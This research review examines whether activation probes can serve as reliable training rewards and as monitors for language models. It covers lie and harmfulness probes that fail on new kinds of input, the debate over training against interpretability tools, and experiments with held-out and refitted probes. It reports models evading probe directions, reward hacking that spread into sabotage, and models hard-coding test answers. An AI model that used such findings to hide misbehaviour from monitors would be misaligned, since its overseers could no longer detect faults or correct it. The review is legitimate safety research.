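The model evidently contains the information, since probes fitted to each kind of lie do well. The comparison isn't exact, because those probes use activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

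An AUROC of 0.13 on lies about hazardous knowledge is worse for training than one of 0.5. The honest answer gets the higher lie score in 87% of pairs, so a reward penalty based on that score would usually favour the lie. Liars' Bench reported a similar AUROC, 0.12, for a different probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents the two kinds of lie in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned a feature of wording or tone that happens to accompany lies in one dataset and honest answers in the other, like the second coordinate above. Cundy and Gleave's detector, also trained on DolusChat, relied partly on wording.

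Making the lies more varied didn't solve the problem. A mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions wasn't the best training set for any of the four tests. Mixing worked in the negation example because it broke the link between the confound and the label. Adding omissions doesn't break such a link if every lie in the training data still differs from every honest answer in the same irrelevant way.

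More flexible probes don't reliably generalise better than linear ones. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) added products of activation coordinates to a linear probe and improved accuracy by up to 10% on some categories of harmful request, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. But its training and test examples came from the same dataset. When Moustafa and colleagues tested a version of this probe on unfamiliar lies, its average AUROC was lower than the linear probe's on Mistral and slightly higher on Gemma 2 27B.

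### One direction for several concepts

In ordinary data, a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so a probe fitted to these examples can't distinguish a harmful request from one the model is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines the exceptions, where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. It uses three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

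At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for refused harmful ones, so they reflected harmfulness more than refusal. Chat models then process a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last of these, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for accepted harmless ones, so they reflected refusal more. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

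Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two directions had different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction switched Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction apparently changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it produce words of refusal.

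A probe fitted at the last prompt token may perform well on standard examples but miss the harmful requests that a model accepts, where a training signal is most needed. Reading an earlier token helps to some extent. A detector built this way from 200 examples recognised 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. On the same requests, Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on labelled text, recognised 46%, 37% and 59%.

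"Unsafe" can also cover several concepts. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studies records of agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as email or payment software. Some records contain openly harmful content. In others, each message looks innocent, but the agent does something the user never authorised, such as paying an invoice it was asked only to review. The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly orthogonal in both models tested. Noise doesn't explain this result, because directions computed from separate halves of the same kind of data had similarities of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other.

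In a further test within a single benchmark, detectors had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of risk and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The below-chance scores are partly a result of the procedure and exaggerate the conflict between the two risks. Before fitting the detectors, Jiao and Anderson removed the direction that separates all unsafe records from safe ones. That direction is roughly a weighted average of the two risk directions, so removing it tends to leave them pointing away from each other. The near-zero similarity is better evidence that a probe for one risk can miss the other.

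### Longer inputs

A probe can also fail when only the text around a request changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on requests buried in code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares several probes with Gemini models that classify the text according to written instructions.

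| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention-based probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-based probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
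| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging fails because the request is such a small part of the prompt that it hardly moves the average. An attention-based probe gives the request more weight, but a million other tokens can still outweigh it.

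Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If each of 900,000 positions in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the prompt would trigger a false alarm about 60% of the time. The probe that takes the highest moving average shows this weakness, flagging 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

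Kramár and colleagues got a better balance by calculating attention within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach solved the problem with multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included such conversations. Reading text instead of activations didn't reliably catch attacks either, since the smallest Gemini model missed more than half of the long ones.

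These probes check users' requests in a deployed product and don't provide rewards, but the same problem would affect a reward for agents, whose records can become very long. If a developer fits an averaging probe to short answers and then uses it on long tasks, a harmful action that takes up a few hundred tokens may receive almost no penalty.

### New agent tasks

Jiao and Anderson measured how much worse a probe performs on a new type of task. They combined six benchmarks of agent records and fitted a linear probe to Qwen3-4B's activations on these records. They trained one version on records from every benchmark and another without the benchmark used for testing. The table also includes AgentDoG, a model of the same size that its developers fine-tuned on labelled agent records.

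| Benchmark | Probe, benchmark in training data | Probe, benchmark left out | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The scores are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes. Random guessing scores about 50 when the classes are balanced, so the probe did worse than chance on TraceSafe when it hadn't been trained on that benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 81.6 to 58.3.

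Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the threshold, which stayed at 0.5 throughout. Some of the probe's drop in macro-F1 may therefore come from a shift in its scores rather than from ranking the records less well. Among the fine-tuned detectors, choosing a new threshold for each benchmark raised the average by 3 points for AgentDoG and by 16 for Qwen3Guard, which is a detector for chat. Jiao and Anderson don't report the same correction for the probe on benchmarks it hadn't seen. A uniform shift in the scores would cancel out under GRPO, so the drop in macro-F1 might overstate the harm to a penalty proportional to the score.

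AgentDoG's scores show that training on labelled text has a similar problem. Its developers tested it on R-Judge, ATBench and part of ASSEBench, and built ATBench with the same methods as its training data. It averages 77 on these three benchmarks and 45 on the others, though the others may be harder. A refined version of the probe, which combined several layers and had trained on none of the benchmarks it was tested on, also averaged 77 on the first three but 54 on the others. If the probe's drop is a rough measure of the difference in difficulty, then difficulty accounts for about 24 points of AgentDoG's 33-point drop, and unfamiliarity for the remaining 9.

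### Intact activations, unsafe behaviour

A probe may still work perfectly on a model whose behaviour has changed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in the activations of 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For example, a request for instructions to build an explosive device is paired with one for instructions to build a birdhouse. The distance is the difference between the two groups' average scores along a direction, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

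Many changes that make models less safe reduced this separation. The separation was between 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations in models without safety training and in some models fine-tuned to remove that training. However, DarkIdol, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, complied with 97% of the 20 in the test and still had a separation of 5.45 in its middle layers. That is well above the 3.5 that Messenger treats as intact, and the direction was nearly the same as in the original model.

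The measurements are imprecise because they rely on 16 pairs of requests, and the typical 95% confidence interval is 3.4 standard deviations wide. The measured separation is also too high, because the same pairs were used to choose the layer, fit the direction and measure the separation. Across all 14 models, the separation explains about 30% of the variation in how often they comply. DarkIdol is a single case, but Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began accepting new harmful requests, while the harmfulness signal at the end of the request barely changed. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal signal also barely changed, which is harder to explain in models that no longer refuse.

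A probe that reads the request measures whether the model recognises harm, but a model can recognise harm and comply anyway. An unchanged AUROC on such a probe is therefore weak evidence of whether training has made the answers safer. Training against this probe could even be counterproductive, because if the loss is differentiated through it, the model can lower the loss by becoming worse at recognising harmful requests. The experiments that reduced harmful answers in Mistral and Llama avoided this problem by scoring the answer's tokens.

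### Labelled training has its own blind spots

The same findings show a weakness of data-based training, which can change how a model responds to harm without changing how it recognises harm. The new response may depend on narrow features of the training examples.

One such feature is how the answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. When they wrote the opening of a compliant answer for a safety-trained model, it often continued with harmful content. A model without safety training became much safer when its answer started with a refusal. Training a model on answers that start to comply and then turn into refusals made it considerably more resistant to compliant openings. More data can also help, since a compliant opening weakened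 Mistral's safety much less after DPO on 5,000 pairs than on 750.

The formatting before the answer matters as well. Zhao and colleagues removed the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and left the harmful request unchanged:

| Model | Requests refused, normal format | Requests refused, end markers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98% | 81.3% |

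Almost all the examples in chat training contain these markers, so a model gets little training in refusing without them. A probe can fail on a new format in a similar way, but here the model's own behaviour depends on the format.

A more consequential gap appears between chat and agent tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including by sabotaging work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agent tasks, so testing only in chat would have missed it. More varied prompts in the safety training helped, which suggests that the narrow range of situations was a large part of the problem.

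Yang and colleagues similarly found that models that refused most harmful requests in chat sent mostly unsafe search queries when a user told them to search first. But training can carry over quite well when the new cases are close to the old ones, as it did to new kinds of misleading hint in Imran and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing both signals on the same shift

None of these experiments trains a model with each signal from the same labels and then tests both versions on a new kind of misbehaviour. The closest comparisons each lack something:

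| Comparison | Same labelled examples | Test on unfamiliar cases | Signal used to train a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues: text and activations | Yes | Yes, new kinds of lie | No |
| Kramár and colleagues: probes and prompted judges | No | Yes, including much longer prompts | No |
| Jiao and Anderson: probe and fine-tuned detector | Yes | No | No |
| Probe loss and DPO on Mistral and Llama | Roughly | New requests and attacks | Yes |

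Goyal and colleagues come closest to isolating what the activations contribute. Adding one layer's activations raised the AUROC on familiar lies by 0.13 on average. On the multiple-choice lies, the reply's text and a short summary of its token probabilities worked best, and adding activations made detection worse. Activations generally helped on other kinds of lie, but they widened the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies. Activations therefore don't consistently improve results in new settings, even for detection.

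Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned detectors on the same labels as their probes. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 84.2 on average, compared with 80.7 for the linear probe and 86.2 for the refined one. However, they made this comparison only with all six benchmarks in the training data. When they left benchmarks out, they compared the probes with detectors that other groups had trained on different data. Fine-tuning the same model again, leaving out each benchmark in turn, would show how well detectors generalise compared with probes trained on the same labels.

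A fair comparison of the training methods would start from one model and one set of labelled answers. One version would be trained directly on the labels with DPO. The others would be trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward from either a text classifier or a probe fitted to the same labels. The probe should read activations from a frozen copy of the model in one run and from the current policy in another. All the reinforcement learning versions should get the same unlabelled prompts, the same number of samples and a similar limit on how far they can move from the original model. Without the text classifier version, an advantage for the probe over DPO could come entirely from training on answers the model generates during training, which DPO doesn't do.

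Researchers should test one kind of change at a time. They could train a model on short chats about fraud, then test it separately on longer chats about fraud, chats about other crimes, and agent tasks involving fraud. If length, topic and type of task all change together, they won't be able to tell which change caused a failure. They would also have to choose penalty weights, thresholds and stopping points on separate data, because tuning on the unfamiliar tasks would stop those tasks from measuring how well the model handles new situations. Human raters or a program should judge the final behaviour, since a judge or probe used in training could fail on the same cases as the model.

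The results need to include the rate of misbehaviour in each setting as well as the increase between them. A model that goes from 5% to 15% has generalised less well than one that goes from 20% to 22%, but it is safer in both settings. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 10% and 15% requires about 700 independent test prompts per model. Each signal also needs several training runs, because more prompts can't show whether a difference comes from the signal or from one lucky run.

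## Can a model still be monitored after it has been trained against a probe?

In the small models tested so far, a probe fitted after training could usually still detect the property that training had targeted. Wehner and Fritz trained a 1-billion-parameter model on preferences chosen by toxicity probes, and newly fitted probes then detected its toxic responses with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training did not reward the model for hiding toxicity from a probe. A text classifier could also label the responses used to fit the new probes, but developers have no comparable source of labels for deception that the text doesn't reveal.

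### The objection

The rule against training on interpretability tools (methods for reading what happens inside a model, including probes) comes from a March 2025 post by Mowshowitz. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the post's central passage, which distinguishes the model's output, the method the model uses to produce it, and the technique people use to inspect that method. Mowshowitz argues that training should use only the output, because the technique is "how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". A model can lower a detector's reading by dropping a bad intention or by hiding it, and training against the detector rewards both.

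The rule is meant to keep the probe useful for monitoring, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each round of training gives a model ten bad habits, a probe detects nine of them, and training against the probe removes those nine. After ten rounds, the model has ten bad habits, none of which the probe detects. Without the probe in training, it would have 100, and the probe would detect 90. Training against the probe has made the model behave much better, but the probe now gives the same reading as it would for a model with no bad habits.

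*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes this process as natural selection. It proposes that developers evaluate the model from before interpretability training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and release both on the same terms. However, evaluating the old version can't reveal faults that the later training introduces, so a good result doesn't show that the new version is safe.

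A second detector might solve the problem. If it also misses one habit in ten, but independently of the first, it will find about nine of the ten that the first one missed, whereas it will find none if it misses the same ones. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, allows developers to train on any measure as long as they keep back others that are uncorrelated with it. The review acknowledges that this correlation is hard to measure. Two detectors can miss the same habits from the start, or both can become less accurate when a model is trained against one of them.

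Byrnes accepts the objection for language models but defends an exception for a system modelled on the brain, in which one part holds beliefs and another holds desires. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs, and the resulting reward changes only the desires, so training doesn't directly distort what the tool reads. A language model has no such separation, because the same parameters affect both what it represents and what it does. Byrnes concedes that even in the brain-like system, the reward will reinforce a deceptive plan if the system happens on one that doesn't trigger the detector.

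### The case for trying it

In February 2026, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Qwen3-4B benchmark, argued that researchers should run experiments to study both the benefits of training on model internals and the risks to interpretability tools. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes the same position.

The case for experiments is partly that every training signal is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers already train against reward models and judges that a policy can exploit, so the risk of exploitation alone doesn't justify a ban on training against probes. Activations might also make it possible to reward something that text can't show, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than because the model has recognised a test. And the auditing that the rule protects isn't very good yet, since lie detectors that average an AUROC of 0.67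 on unfamiliar lies provide little independent check even if no one trains against them.

The best reply is that training on activations leaves developers no deeper level to inspect if the warning signs disappear. If they train only on outputs and the bad outputs disappear, they can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* answers that activations allow many different checks. Developers can hold back probes fitted at other layers or on other data, and fit new ones after training. By contrast, if a penalty on the written reasoning moves a computation out of the text, no monitor that reads the text will find it.

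Critics also worry that if a probe penalty appears to stop reward hacking, a developer under commercial pressure may adopt it unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem. Research that makes the penalty more effective could then lead more developers to use it before anyone can reliably check the result. This is a reason to test detectors as well as behaviour, which several studies in this field have not done.

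Opinion is more divided on refitted probes. A frozen probe covers one direction, so a model can evade it while leaving the property readable along another. A repeatedly refitted probe finds the property wherever it moves and penalises it again, so a model can avoid the penalty for good only by behaving better or by no longer representing the property in a way that a probe can read. The same pressure seems to have made refitted probes effective on Mistral and Llama. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports results for the best-behaved version from each run that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. New linear probes on these versions still had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, but a much longer run might give a different result.

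### Goodfire's alternative

Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. It concedes that if the training data push a model towards some behaviour and a developer merely blocks the direction associated with it, the model will learn another way to produce the behaviour. The essay's guiding principle is therefore to avoid working against the training data.

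Its example is a set of texts in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on them improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which another program labels in plain language. For a feature with direction d, the effect of a text is estimated as

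effect = average over tokens of aₜ · (d · gₜ)

where aₜ is how strongly the feature is active at token t, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation there. A large effect for a feature labelled "pirate speech" indicates that training on the text would change how the model uses that feature. The developer could then keep the arithmetic and leave out the accent.

Leaving out the pirate style is the difficult step, because removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails for the reason above. Goodfire cites several methods that try to avoid this failure, including preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training. The model then already talks like a pirate, so training puts less pressure on its parameters to change. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

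*Goodfire and training on interpretability* leaves open whether choosing among parts of the gradient escapes the original objection. The choice would escape it if the labels were correct and covered everything the model could learn from a text. Otherwise, the model can learn an unwanted lesson through a part of the gradient that nobody has labelled or understood. A developer who keeps selecting against the labelled part would favour the lessons that the labels miss. The method may still improve on ordinary training, which accepts every lesson in the data, but its safety depends on how complete the labels are.

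For rewards, Goodfire relies on a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, as in Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims. It also proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training needs tools fast enough to run at every step, but a final audit happens only once, so it can use slower ones, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, or agents that investigate a model over a long period. Goodfire acknowledges that all these tools may rest on the same assumptions about how models represent information, which would limit their independence. It calls the solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

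### Old probes and new ones

An experimenter can check a trained model with three kinds of probe, and each answers a different question:

| Probe | Fitted | If its AUROC is high after training | If its AUROC is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training probe | Before training | The signal used in training still ranks responses well | The model has evaded it, or its activations have drifted |
| Held-out probe | Before training, on other examples, and never used in training | Any evasion was specific to the training probe | The change also affects detectors that training never used |
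| Newly fitted probe | After training, on the trained model's activations | The property is still readable, if the labels are right | The property is harder to read, or the labels are too few or too poor |

A developer who installed a held-out probe as a monitor before training needs that same probe to keep working afterwards. A high AUROC for a probe fitted after training only shows that someone with good labels could build a replacement.

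A held-out probe adds more when it differs more from the training probe. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to separate sets of 500 responses, and the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.25. If all the directions had length 1 and training moved every activation 4 units against one of them, that probe's score would fall by 4 and the others' scores by about 1. Held-out probes can therefore still work after an evasion aimed at a single direction.

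But the ten probes are less independent than this number suggests. They all read the same layer, and their labels came from the same text classifier. If that classifier mistakes swearing for toxicity, every probe will probably learn the mistake. Probes fitted to only 500 examples also pick up a lot of noise, which makes their directions differ even when the probes detect the same thing.

If training lowers every response's probe score by the same amount, their order doesn't change and the AUROC stays high, but a threshold set before training can miss many bad responses. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened when they put a probe's score into the loss, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Choosing that threshold requires labelled responses from the trained model.

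### The toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz used all three kinds of probe on Gemma-3-1B. They chose a version without safety training because the safety-trained version rarely responded toxically. They built preference pairs from the model's own responses to 10,000 toxic comments and trained it on them with DPO. The labels came from the text classifier in one run, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in the third. They then used the text classifier to measure the toxicity of the model's responses to 100 new comments.

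They also fine-tuned the model for one pass over 10,000 toxic comments, either normally or with the probe penalty in the loss. The aim was for the model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probe | Held-out probe | Newly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, classifier's labels | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe's labels | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
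| DPO, ten probes' labels | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 23% of the comments, or 22% when measured again for the fine-tuning runs. All three DPO runs reduced this rate. The run using the classifier's labels reduced it most, as expected, since the same classifier scored the responses. General language ability hardly changed in any of the runs.

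The AUROCs are more surprising, because probes became least accurate in the run that never used one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe labels requires the model to distinguish responses that the probe scores differently, which would help preserve the features the probe uses. The classifier's labels may depend on other features. This explanation is plausible, but neither kind of run rewards the model for remaining readable to probes. Both train on text with fixed labels, so a change in the activations alone could not affect the loss.

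The DPO runs don't test the main objection. Mowshowitz worries that a model will learn to evade a detector that keeps scoring it, but in these runs the probe only labelled the data before training began. The runs do suggest that a developer can use a probe to label data once and still be able to probe the model later.

The new probe's AUROC of 0.770 is also hard to interpret, because the held-out probe reached 0.866 on the same model. Both probes are linear, so toxicity must have remained more readable than the new probe's score indicates. A new probe should normally do better than one fitted before the activations changed, but this one may have had too few toxic examples, since 500 responses from a model that is toxic 11% of the time contain only about 55. The held-out probes give a fairer comparison. With them, the difference between classifier labels and one probe's labels is 0.07 instead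 of 0.16.

Chance could account for many of the differences. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. With 100 test comments, the 3-point difference between 11% and 14% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and even the 8-point fall from 23% to 15% has a margin of 11 points. If the AUROC of 0.770 comes from the same 100 responses, only 11 of which were toxic, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.94, which includes the 0.926 measured after training on one probe's labels.

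#### The penalty in the loss

The fine-tuning runs are closer to the disputed case because the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations. The training probe was slightly less accurate with the penalty (0.942) than without it (0.974), while the newly fitted probe stayed at 0.973. This is what we would expect if the model were mildly evading a single direction.

However, the penalty hardly changed the behaviour. It lowered the share of toxic responses from 38% to 35%, still far above the original 22%. The same fine-tuning without a penalty gave 40% in another set of runs, so the effect is about the size of the variation between runs. The effect may be weak partly because the probe read an activation averaged over all the tokens in a batch, which blurs the difference between toxic comments and others.

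Wehner and Fritz also tried stronger penalties and three ways of combining ten probes. With the penalty coefficient λ at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, toxicity stayed between 32% and 42% and showed no consistent trend. Since a thousandfold increase in λ left behaviour about the same, the model may well be avoiding the penalty in some way other than becoming less toxic. Probe accuracy at λ = 1,000 would have been the best test of this, but they report only toxicity for these runs.

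Toxicity is probably an easy case for monitoring as well, because a model has to represent the meaning of an insult to write one, and the insult is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz also can't tell what a high AUROC means for the responses that are no longer toxic, since training may have removed the toxic reasoning behind them or changed only their wording.

### Where the labels for a new probe come from

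A newly fitted probe needs accurate labels of what the trained model does. A text classifier can label the model's responses for toxicity, and a short program can detect test tampering by checking whether the model rewrote the tests. These labels come from outside the model, so a change in its activations can't corrupt them.

Deception that succeeds leaves no such evidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and a judge recognises 60 of these but labels the other 40 honest. A new probe could learn to rank the 60 above all the other answers, which would give it a measured AUROC of 1. If it scored the hidden 40 no differently from honest answers, its true AUROC would be 0.8 and it would miss all 40. Testing would not reveal this, even with more labels from the same judge, because those labels would contain the same kind of mistake.

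A developer could instead fit the new probe to cases of deception that are known for certain, such as lies the model tells when instructed to. That works only if the model represents its own hidden deception in the same way. The review of July 2026 describes a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas* that shows how this can fail. Models trained without any probe in the reward learned to pass a programming test by writing the expected answer into the code. General deception probes had an AUROC of about 0.99 before training and 0.38 to 0.66 afterwards on this behaviour. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, these included probes fitted after training, so refitting on general examples of deception was not enough. A new probe fitted to examples of the cheating itself had an AUROC of 1.

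The models had also become more willing to describe this kind of cheating as acceptable, and the share of responses endorsing it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. They may therefore have stopped representing it as deception, in which case a deception probe would give a low score even though the model had hidden nothing. The activations still contained information about the cheating, but finding it required knowing what to look for and having examples of it.

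This result also complicates the rule that developers should train only on outputs. In this experiment, as in the toxicity experiment with classifier labels, detectors lost accuracy even though training never used them. Keeping a probe out of training removes the training pressure to evade it, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Developers who audit with probes therefore have to retest them after any substantial training, which requires labelled examples of the relevant behaviour.

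One partial remedy is to train a copy of the model to deceive in a known way and test whether the auditing probe detects the deception. Researchers then know which answers are deceptive, even if the text gives no sign. But the copy may represent its planted deception differently from a model that learned to deceive by itself, so success on the copy would be encouraging but not conclusive.

### Use by frontier developers

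The main reason to doubt that frontier developers will soon train on activation signals is that it would complicate training systems that are large, heavily optimised and expensive to interrupt. These systems would have to score activations by either running a probe while the model writes or processing each answer a second time. Refitting the probe during training would complicate them further.

Others think the engineering is easy, perhaps a few days' work, because a linear probe adds almost no computation. Yang and colleagues reported an overhead of 0.3% per step, which supports this for small models. Commercial tools are also reducing the work. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, in July 2026, together with a reproduction of its method for using probes as rewards. This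 makes the technique available to companies that adapt open models, regardless of what frontier developers decide.

Frontier developers use activations to examine their models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. The search flagged transcripts in which the activity of certain features was in the top 1% of its range. It found strategic manipulation, attempts to get around security measures, and rule-breaking accompanied by features associated with guilt.

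The summary describes this as monitoring and doesn't mention a reward based on the features. It is a secondhand account of one system card, so it can't show what Anthropic does in general or what other developers do. Finding out whether any developer reports training on activation signals would require a systematic reading of the 2026 system cards and technical reports, and a developer might train on these signals without reporting it.

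Monitoring can also influence training when the reward doesn't include a probe. If developers repair a training task or discard a version of the model because a transcript was flagged, they partly select for models that trigger fewer flags. This selection is much weaker than a penalty applied to millions of answers, because it comes from a small number of human decisions. Over many versions, though, it could favour misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect. Developers who want an independent final check would need to keep some detectors out of these decisions too.
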